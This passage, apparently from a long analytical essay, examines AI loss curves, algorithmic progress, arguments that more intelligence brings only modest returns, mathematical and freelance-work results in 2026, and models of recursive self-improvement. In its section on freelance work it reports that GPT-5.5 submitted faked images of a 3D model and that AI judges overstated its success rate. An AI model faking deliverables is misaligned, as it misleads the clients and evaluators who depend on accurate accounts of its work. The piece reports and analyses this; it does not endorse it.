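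Loss and ability didn't speed up at the same time. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by improvement two to three times faster than that of other models, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. When the loss began to fall steeply in 2026, two broad indexes of capability showed no matching acceleration, according to Techkoll. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long stretch of output to work through a problem. Improving that skill raises test scores without changing the loss. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain both mismatches.

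### Spending or better methods?

Loss can fall because developers spend more or because they learn to get more from the same spending. If only spending had risen since 2020, companies would have moved along the same curve of loss against spending. Better methods lower that curve, so a given loss costs less to reach.

A convenient way to combine the two is to multiply. If better methods let a developer reach the same result with a third of the computing power, we can say that *effective* computing power has tripled. Several groups have estimated how fast methods improve in this sense:

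| Estimate | Period | Yearly gain from better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012 to 2023 | about 2.8 times |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | recent models | about 3.5 times |
| Patel and Han | 2019 to 2025 | about 1.9 times |

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations and found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. The 95 percent interval is 5 to 14 months, so the yearly gain in efficiency could be from 1.8 to 5.3 times.

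Patel and Han (2026) took a more direct approach in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They collected each year's best public training recipe and best public collection of text, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better text had made training 12 times more efficient over six years, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44 times, or 1.9 times a year.

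Their figure may be lower because their models were small, and many methods help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves 10 percent of the computing power in a small training run but 75 percent in one 100,000 times larger. Patel and Han add that better recipes may have been useful mainly because they made large runs possible, since very large models tend to become unstable during training or run out of memory. Spending and better methods each make the other more worthwhile, so part of the progress can't be credited to either alone.

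Methods can also differ greatly between developers at the same time. Magic matched the error of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for around half a million dollars. At the rate of progress Ho and colleagues found, a fiftyfold saving would normally take nearly four years. The computing power needed for a given level of intelligence can evidently fall very fast, even while, with fixed methods, each further level takes as much as ever.

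Without a chart that plots OpenAI's loss against training computing power, which Raschka would like to see, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the steep fall in 2026 came from spending and how much from methods. As a rough estimate, if the loss starts at 0.9 and the exponent of 0.05 applies to OpenAI's code, the slow trend corresponds to effective computing power growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, and the fast trend to a factor of about 45. With an exponent of 0.1, the factors are about 1.3 and 7.

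The slow figure is surprising because better methods alone should have delivered more than 1.6 times a year, without any increase in spending. Something seems to have held back OpenAI's pretraining. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI tried and failed to scale it up for two years. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, and then use computing power for which it had lacked a model worth training. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, similarly described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but considers it the best so far.

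The averages fit this explanation. With an exponent of 0.05, the formula implies that effective computing power rose 37-fold between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the model with a loss of 0.76 in the autumn of 2026. That is about 2.8-fold a year, the same as the long-run estimate for better methods. By this estimate, progress was delayed for a long time and then recovered rapidly, with no acceleration over the period as a whole. The match is partly luck, since the right exponent could easily be different and spending surely rose as well.

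Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, is a useful check because Anthropic didn't have the same setback as OpenAI. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, and that Anthropic's then seems to have fallen faster too, though less clearly. The companies used different text, so only the trends are comparable. The steady decline in Anthropic's loss before 2026 supports the idea that OpenAI was catching up. Anthropic's apparent speed-up needs another explanation, such as larger training runs, better methods or the growing use of AI in research.

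## The case that more intelligence pays only modestly

A falling loss shows that developers are building better models, but it doesn't measure what a better model can achieve. If a mind far cleverer than any scientist could plan only one step further ahead, or finish a ten-year project in nine years, extra intelligence would change little even if it took no resources to produce.

People who think more intelligence helps only modestly usually give four reasons. Many problems require a search through exponentially many possibilities, so a great deal more thinking lets a planner see only slightly further ahead. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress depends on experiments, materials and institutions as well as thought. And in chaotic systems, small errors grow so quickly that nobody can predict far ahead.

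In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses several of these arguments against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may get close to human intelligence.

All four arguments also require that people already be near the point where extra intelligence stops helping much. If returns start to diminish only far above the human level, there is still plenty to gain.

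### Looking further ahead

Chess shows the arithmetic behind the search argument. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, so a program that checks every line of play *d* turns deep has to examine about $35^d$ of them. If it has enough computing power for *N* lines, it can look

$$d = \frac{\ln N}{\ln 35}$$

turns ahead. A computer a million times faster therefore sees only 3.9 turns further. Chess programs save effort by skipping lines that can't affect their choice, which at best doubles the figure to 7.8.

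The computer scientist Toby Walsh points out in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that even exponential growth in computing power can't keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially, and that some problems can't be solved by any computer. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution.

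A forum post, *How Smart Are Humans?*, applies this to minds above the human level. It suggests, in what its author labels free speculation, that we would get "AI geniuses, but not AI gods" if human brains already use something close to the best possible methods for learning and planning. Machines would then gain from greater speed and memory but not much from better methods. The post gives the example of programs that search for a way to make a long logical formula true. Programmers can speed them up in many ways, but the worst formulas will always take exponentially long unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false.

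But the worst case is often a poor guide to the problems people care about. Engineers routinely solve logical formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables, because formulas that describe real circuits have a structure that programs can exploit. Finding the shape a protein folds into is intractable in the worst case under standard simplified models, but proteins in cells fold all the time, and in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many of their shapes accurately. Evolution kept the proteins that fold reliably, so the hard cases rarely come up. Walsh accepts that much of the theory concerns worst cases, but replies that shortcuts also have limits and that for some problems even finding a good approximate answer is intractable.

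The chess formula also treats intelligence as speed. A player with better judgement can ignore most moves. If it considers 3 moves per turn instead of 35, it can look 3.2 times as far ahead while examining the same number of lines. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, examined about 80,000 positions a second in its 2017 match against Stockfish, which examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games out of 100 and lost none. It used far more computing power on each position, but the match still shows how much search good judgement can replace. Walsh points out that a dog that thought faster still wouldn't play chess. That is as good a reason not to use speed as a stand-in for intelligence as it is not to expect much from speed alone.

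Nobody knows whether human methods are close to the best possible. A commenter on the forum post argues that they aren't, at least in AI research. In 2000 a paper in *Nature* described the benefits of ReLU, a simple function that sets how strongly an artificial neuron responds. Researchers ignored it until they rediscovered it around 2010, and by 2015 they were using it almost everywhere. A machine that had read and tested everything could have saved those years. The post's author replies that checking every idea is an intractable search, so even an ideal machine would miss things that look obvious afterwards.

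### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. He cites drug research, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

The best-known evidence comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate of some measure of progress by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives their main figures:

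| | Period | Rate of progress | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 1971 to 2014 | steady, doubling about every two years | 18 times |
| Yields of major US crops | 1969 to 2009 | steady, about 1.5% a year | 6 to 24 times, depending on the crop |
| US economy as a whole | since the 1930s | slower than before | 20 times |

On these figures, a chip researcher 18 times as productive as today's would only match the progress per person of the early 1970s. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagines AI doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort, and says this would be in line with Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip density. Thorstad uses the figures to object that the effort behind Moore's law grew substantially.

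But the same figures show rising returns if we count transistors instead of growth rates. Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort rose 18-fold, so ideas did get harder to find, with each doubling taking about 14 percent more research than the one before. As in Yudkowsky's Intel example, progress was exponentially hard, but output grew faster than input, so each unit of research added more transistors over time.

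The essay in Asterisk disputes whether ideas got harder to find at all. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from results such as crop yields. If researchers bred excellent seeds and farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate and research would appear to have failed. Teresa Fort and colleagues therefore counted patents instead. The average firm's patents per dollar of research have risen by 50 percent since 1977, though the figure varies so much that they are more confident there was no steep fall than that there was a rise. The number of "breakthrough" patents per dollar has tripled. These are patents whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

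If invention hasn't slowed, something must be stopping inventions from raising output. Ryan Decker and colleagues found that individual US firms kept growing more productive at the same rate, but less productive firms took market share from more productive ones. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates trace most of the decline in business dynamism to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders, though nobody is sure why they don't.

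Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, since firms also file them to block rivals or bargain with them. The market explanation also fits chips badly. Engineers measure transistor density directly, and the denser chips reached customers, but each doubling still took more researchers than the last. The explanation is more plausible for the wider economy, but it doesn't support large returns on intelligence. If good inventions already go unused, a cleverer inventor would produce more unused inventions.

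Another weakness in the pessimists' case is that Bloom and colleagues measured the effect of *more* researchers, not better ones. Eighteen people of ordinary ability can't necessarily do what one exceptional person can, just as eighteen average chess players who vote on each move won't beat the world champion. Thorstad replies that the easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them. That is true, but which ideas count as easy depends on the researcher's ability.

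### Waiting for experiments and materials

Even a brilliant researcher has to wait for cells to grow. Thorstad borrows the arithmetic from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process can go faster and one tenth can't, the whole process can never become more than ten times faster. In general, if thinking takes a fraction *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

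$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |

In the first row, making thought another hundred times faster hardly matters, because waiting already takes up nearly all the time that remains.

The formula assumes that better thinking leaves the other work unchanged, but better thinking can often remove some of that work. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If a smarter team could choose candidates well enough that half succeeded, it would need to test two drugs for each approval instead of ten, though each trial would take as long as before. Such a team could also run many experiments at once. Some waits would remain, because a study that tracks side effects over ten years cannot be shortened.

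Thorstad adds physical limits to the list of obstacles. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. These are real obstacles to faster hardware, but the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a point-by-point reply to Walsh, that the ultimate limits may be too far away to matter. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Physics evidently allows much more intelligence per watt than today's machines achieve.

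### Predicting chaotic systems

Suppose today's measurements of a chaotic system have an error of δ, which doubles every τ days. If a forecast is useless once the error reaches Δ, it is useful for

$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

days. If τ is two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days. The real atmosphere is worse, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems. Each refinement of the measurements therefore adds less time than the last. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that this puts a ceiling of two or three weeks on detailed forecasts, however good the instruments.

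Thorstad cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that found a similar pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In all five, computing power grew exponentially and performance roughly linearly. Thorstad also notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, and that few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

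New methods have since broken the pattern in at least two of the five fields. AlphaFold 2 suddenly improved protein prediction. DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) makes a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on a single chip, and it beat the leading conventional system on about 90 percent of the measures tested. Conventional systems run simulations on supercomputers, while GraphCast learned from decades of weather records. It still depended on the earlier work, because conventional models had helped compile those records, and it hasn't extended Lorenz's limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

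Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of ability that has kept growing exponentially. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate, and so is chess strength if we measure it by the odds of winning instead of by Elo.

People often achieve their aims without predicting much. A cyclist can't forecast every gust but corrects for each one as it comes. An engineer who doesn't know when the next storm will arrive can still build a house that will survive it. Chaos strictly limits only the gains that depend on detailed forecasts, and a cleverer agent will look for plans that don't need them.

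### How soon do returns diminish?

Walsh's most general argument is that AI systems usually improve quickly at first and then run into difficulties. A machine could improve itself forever and still not get far. Suppose it starts with an intelligence of 1, its first improvement adds ½, and each later improvement adds half as much as the one before. Its intelligence is then

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 2,$$

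so it never does more than double. Yampolskiy answers that diminishing gains don't always add up to a finite total. The series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit.

This series grows extremely slowly, though. A machine that followed it would pass 5 after 82 improvements and 10 after 12,366. If each improvement took a week, getting from 5 to 10 would take more than two centuries. So Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but in practice an unlimited total can be as disappointing as a limited one. Neither series comes from data, so we can't tell from the dispute which of them, if either, AI follows.

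Walsh also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, who proposed a "complexity brake". As scientists understand a natural system better, they need ever more specialised knowledge to make further progress. This may slow machines less than people. Thorstad agrees that human research productivity has declined partly because researchers must master so much knowledge, and that machines excel at mastering it.

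Many people who discuss AI expect intelligence to be "easy", meaning that returns won't diminish much just above the human level. Sceptics find this baffling, because returns on nearly everything diminish eventually, and they see no reason to be confident that this happens only far beyond the cleverest humans. The usual answer is that difficult births, the brain's need for food and slow childhoods stopped human intelligence from increasing further, and none of these limits a machine. There is no obvious reason why the most intelligence a human body can support should also be the most that is useful. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks intelligence naturally peaks at the human level, but it is about why evolution stopped there and doesn't establish how much a greater mind would achieve.

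Whether progress seems to slow or accelerate also depends on where we start measuring, so sceptics and optimists can each choose a part of the curve that supports their view. Progress seems to slow when a system that is already fairly accurate keeps halving its errors. But it seems to accelerate when a system starts with a low success rate and each improvement doubles it, for example from 6.25 percent to 12.5, 25 and 50.

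Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with the optimists, because the claim that machines will exceed people as far as people exceed mice is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. But the evidence needed depends on the size of the claim. It takes much more support to show that intelligence will rise a thousandfold than to show that minds somewhat better than ours would be very useful, and people already have some experience with minds somewhat better than their own.

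### Small advantages and gifted people

Contests can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in results. If one player has a 55 percent chance of winning each game, with no draws, that player wins about 84 percent of 101-game matches and more than 99.9 percent of 1,001-game matches. Trading, litigation and war all involve many small encounters. The first inventor to file a patent may also get the whole market, even if a rival was a week behind.

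Much of this benefit comes from others' losses. Two trading firms may both need cleverer software to survive, yet end up no richer once both have it. An agent can therefore gain enormously from a little more intelligence while society gains almost nothing. Such gains matter a good deal to anyone worried about machines that compete with people, but they are weak evidence that intelligence speeds up progress in general.

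Gifted scientists are better evidence for that idea, since von Neumann's discoveries were useful to everyone and his brain was apparently of ordinary size. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a similar argument about Alan Turing, whose work founded computer science. Chalmers suggests that Turing was only a little better at designing systems than an average person, yet he designed a computer while an average person would design nothing important.

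Thorstad has two objections to the Turing example. First, Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries had not yet been made, so the example shows nothing about later stages. Second, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. If so, Turing was exceptional in some ability narrower than general intelligence, and his lead in that ability may not have been small.

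History also suggests that exceptional people are easier to replace than their fame implies, so adding one more makes less difference. Newton and Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection. If one person in either pair had never lived, the world would probably still have had the idea a few years later. These cases are weaker evidence about a mind that could solve problems on which every gifted person had already failed.

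### Mathematics in 2026

In mathematics, AI has become such a mind. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that on May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. By August, according to Willison (2026), OpenAI had solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, for less than $2,000 each. On November 20, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how regularly prime numbers are spaced.

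djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, so the pace was at least 68 times the earlier average. The previous record for a single year was four.

This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the search argument. A proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each step is one of $10^{100}$ candidates, and some of the new proofs are hundreds of pages long, so the models can't have tried the possibilities one by one. They also didn't mainly look for counterexamples, which might have suited a fast but shallow searcher. In djbinder's top 300, counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

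The results also count against the idea that people had already discovered nearly everything within reach, because machines solved problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve. In 2016 Walsh expected machines to need another 30 or 40 years to surpass human intelligence, but they took ten to surpass people at solving open problems in mathematics.

Some of the proofs got a lot out of ideas that people already had. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model used it in what Sauer calls "deeply creative solutions" to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The ReLU story is another example. If human knowledge contains many useful combinations of ideas that nobody has had time to try, a mind that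 has read everything can do a great deal before it needs a wholly new idea, but it might also use those combinations up.

Most attempts to solve open math problems with AI still fail. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October 6 release of results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had posed to a model. The model completely solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of the 4,000. A typical result took around three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knows whether the other problems need ten times as much effort or a million times as much, and we would learn much more about diminishing returns from the answer than from the successes.

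Solving a famous problem may also be worth little to anyone outside mathematics. The most striking result in the October release was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues rate its theoretical significance as unprecedented and its practical value as none. The result makes some tests for prime numbers certain rather than almost certain, but the almost certain versions were already fast and good enough. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* warns that mathematical results differ greatly in significance, and relies on mathematicians' opinions to sort them into tiers. The number of problems solved is therefore a more reliable measure of what intelligence can do than of how much it is worth.

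### Paid work and profit

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring economic value. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains how it works. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 real projects from 358 freelancers, in 23 fields that include architecture, animation and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

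When the index appeared in October 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent by July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months.

Not all of the rise came from greater intelligence. Fable 5 worked in a loop with a second AI that acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending back faulty work. It could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for its rivals. But extra money only helps a system that can turn it into better work, and the Center for AI Safety credits the loop with making that possible.

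In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, their research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two scored 65 percent on average. In a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

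A score of 65 percent can be worth much less than 65 percent of an employee, because one failed task can spoil a whole job. If a job has ten tasks that must all succeed, raising a worker's success rate on each from 80 to 99 percent raises the chance of completing the job from 11 to 90 percent. Economists call this the O-ring model, after the small rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. It predicts a long period in which better AI brings little profit, followed by a short one in which it brings a lot.

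So far, profits fit the first of those periods. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 37 percent of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that the share had stopped growing. Judged by this figure alone, a year of extraordinary progress in AI achieved almost nothing.

That would be too hasty. The figure counts companies, not the size of their gains, so it stays the same if a company's gain grows from a thousand dollars to a billion. Competition can also pass the benefit on to customers as lower prices and leave profits unchanged. The survey also came out before the autumn's models. Companies took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to redesign factories built around a central steam engine. We would expect a slow start from AI too, whether it eventually turns out to be worth a little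 or a great deal.

The freelance market seems to be changing rather than collapsing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with the freelancing platform Upwork, found that clients were asking for different combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion is consistent with the low share of projects that AI could complete alone for most of the year.

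### Why mathematics pays sooner than medicine or management

Mathematics is almost entirely thought, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table of speed-ups, or below it. Its results are also unusually easy to check. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI settled an open problem from 1939 on a Sunday afternoon in July, and that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. Leech and colleagues found that 42 percent of the October results came with a complete proof that a computer could check. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts and easily discard the bad ones, and developers can train it on the ones that worked.

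Freelance work has no such shortcut. When the Center for AI Safety replaced the human judges on its index with AI judges, the AI judges overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. A thousand attempts are little better than one when checking them takes nearly as much skill as doing the work.

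In laboratory science, ideas have to be tested by experiment, and experiments are slow. A model can propose a hundred drugs in an afternoon, but somebody has to make them, test them in animals and then in people, and wait for the results. Better judgement about which drugs to test can prevent many failed trials, so the benefit of more intelligence should be well above that of faster thinking alone, though it should take years to arrive.

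The economy also limits the returns on intelligence, because people spend only so much on any one thing. If AI did a tenth of all work for free, the same output would cost about 10 percent less, which is a useful but modest gain. Spending would then shift towards whatever is still scarce, such as land, energy, or work that customers want a person to do. Intelligence is worth much more if it can also make those things cheaper or create products that nobody could buy before. For example, steam engines were first used to pump water out of mines, and an estimate of their value based on the cost of pumping would have left out the railways.

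## What happens when gains in intelligence are reinvested

Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, which made coal cheaper and so made the engines cheaper to run. AI research could contain a much tighter feedback loop, because a machine that does AI research can help build one that does it better. Exponential difficulty alone doesn't determine whether such a loop speeds up or slows down.

Suppose each level of intelligence takes *b* times as much research to reach as the one before, and each level multiplies the research the machines do in a year by *a*. Each level then takes *b/a* times as long to reach as the previous one. With *b* = 2 and *a* = 1.5, each level takes a third longer than the last. If the first takes a year, the tenth takes about 13 years.

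With *b* = 2 and *a* = 3, every step takes a third less time than the last. All the later steps together take

$$\frac23 + \frac49 + \frac{8}{27} + \cdots = 2$$

times as long as the first. If the first step takes a year, the machines pass every level, however high, within three years. No real process could do that, so the model must fail somewhere along the way, but it could describe a great deal of progress before it does.

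Intelligence is equally hard to produce in both examples, since each level takes twice as much work as the last. The examples differ only in how much each level improves a machine's ability to do AI research. A machine that got much better at medicine but no better at designing machines would have *a* = 1, and each step would take twice as long as the one before.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

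Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes by comparison with a nuclear reactor. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. For intelligence, *k* stands for the return on reinvested thinking.

In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is well below 1. A machine that invests *w* units of work to improve itself gets back only log(*w*). With natural logarithms, 1,000 units return about 6.908. If the machine adds that to the original investment, the return rises only to log(1,006.908), or about 6.915. Another round raises the return by less than 0.00001.

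In this calculation, the machine reinvests only its latest return, but a real machine could keep working and add to the total every year. Suppose the number of units of work it does each year equals its ability, which starts at 6.9. Doubling its ability takes a million units in total, which would still take it about 78,000 years.

The fizzle comes from a second assumption, that a mind with twice the ability does only twice the work. In the example with *a* and *b*, each level multiplied the amount of research, so progress could accelerate even though each level was exponentially harder to reach. Pessimists therefore need to show both that intelligence is exponentially hard to increase and that each gain adds little to research.

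In "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. AI takes over a growing share of the work, and growth gradually speeds up. No single machine has much effect compared with billions of people. The change could still be dramatic. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's prediction that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

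In the "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1. Yudkowsky supports this case partly with the fossil record, which is hard to interpret because of rising selection and culture. He also argues, without relying on fossils, that farming, science and computers all helped people make further discoveries, but people couldn't use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could buy more hardware or rewrite its own software, so past economic growth may be a poor guide to how fast it would improve. This is a good reason to expect a new feedback loop, but it doesn't establish that its *k* is above 1.

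### Designers and the machines they design

The intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the *proportionality thesis*. This is the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design one that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach a level far above human intelligence.

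Chalmers describes how reinvesting gains in intelligence might fail to sustain growth. A 10 percent gain might lead to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, so that the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. Thorstad points out that even a slight decline in research productivity adds up over many cycles. If the first gain is 10 percent and each later percentage gain is 95 percent as large as the one before, the machines never exceed about seven times their original intelligence.

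Chalmers's argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. He concedes that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first, so he restricts it to measures that roughly match our ordinary judgements of who is more intelligent. The argument does not require general intelligence. Programming ability might be enough, if better programmers can create still better programmers. Other abilities would then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability, and such a correlation is more plausible for scientific skill than for wisdom.

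Bostrom's *Superintelligence* puts the question as a fraction:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}.$$

*Optimisation power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. *Recalcitrance* is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Once the system does most of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially.

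Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, objects that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence, as optimization power does. If both double whenever intelligence doubles, they cancel out, and intelligence grows by the same amount each year. Benthall says Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility. That is a little unfair, since according to Thorstad, Bostrom accepts that improvements to computer emulations of human brains might soon bring diminishing returns. But Thorstad agrees that Bostrom gives too little reason to expect recalcitrance to stay low for long. For example, training a machine on a larger library would improve it, but the supply of books is limited.

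Benthall also argues that a machine can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting its own code. Its calculations can't become more accurate than perfect or run faster than its hardware allows, and better data has to come from the outside world. These limits are real, but how far a machine could improve before reaching them depends on how inefficient it is to begin with. Recent savings in training costs suggest that current systems are still very inefficient.

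Brian Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, questions why self-improvement should be a turning point. He argues that something much simpler than yourself is usually easier to improve than something as clever as you are. When people were far more intelligent than their machines, they could also use the human mind as a working example to aim for. A machine at the frontier of intelligence has neither advantage when it tries to improve itself. Tomasik compares it to a company that leads its market and can no longer copy its competitors' designs.

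The success of training on human text supports him, since copying people evidently helped a great deal. But AI developers mostly improve models by improving the training process, which is much simpler than the resulting model, rather than by understanding the model's mind and editing it. A machine could also improve the training process without fully understanding itself or its successor. The mathematical results of 2026 also show that progress didn't stop when machines ran out of human solutions to copy.

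Tomasik also points out that an exponential curve can start out slower than a straight line. Suppose a machine's intelligence starts at 100, and people can raise it by 10 points a year, while the machine alone could raise it by only 2 percent a year. Self-improvement would take about 135 years to catch up. He thinks the best argument for an explosion is that computers are fast and easy to copy. Even if progress took many years of thinking, machines could do that thinking in what would be days for us.

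### The growth equation

Economists and AI researchers often describe such a loop with the equation

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^r.$$

Here *A* is the ability of the AI system, or in many models the efficiency of its software, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *r* shows how much a better system speeds up further improvement. Each doubling of *A* takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before:

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth |
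|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | as the square of time |
| 1 | the same | exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | infinite at a finite date |
| 2 | half | infinite at a finite date |

When *r* is below 1, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When *r* is 1, doublings come at regular intervals. Above 1, they come faster and faster until the curve becomes vertical, which mathematicians call a *singularity*. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the curve reaches infinity after two years. Thorstad describes a faster example from Bostrom, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

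Predictions of infinite growth have a poor record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing as it had. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Ord doubts that anyone who uses such models for AI expects ability to become infinite. A model like this can still be useful if it fits well over a large range before it breaks down.

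The exponent comes from two quantities in a standard model of research:

$$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta.$$

The first, *λ*, measures how much research speeds up when more researchers work at once. It is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, which economists call "stepping on toes". The second, *β*, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, or "fishing out". If neither had any effect, software would improve by a steady percentage each year and *r* would be 1. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, which raises *r* by *λ*. Harder ideas lower it by *β*. Progress therefore accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*.

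For example, if *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, then *r* is 1.2. If *β* is 0.8, *r* is 0.8 and progress slows, even though the number of AI researchers is still rising.

Ord notes that this describes an explosion in the *amount* of research labour, since the AI researchers get cheaper to run but no cleverer. They could also work on becoming more intelligent, so he suggests treating the result as something like a lower bound.

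### The time around the loop

Yudkowsky's reactor example shows that the speed of growth depends on how quickly neutrons come out, as well as on *k*. In the first human-made reactor, in Chicago in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. With the same *k* and no delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

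Ord calls the equivalent delay in AI the *generation time*, the time it takes for an improvement to help produce the next one. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so it leaves this delay out, but a company has to train a better model before that model can work on its successor.

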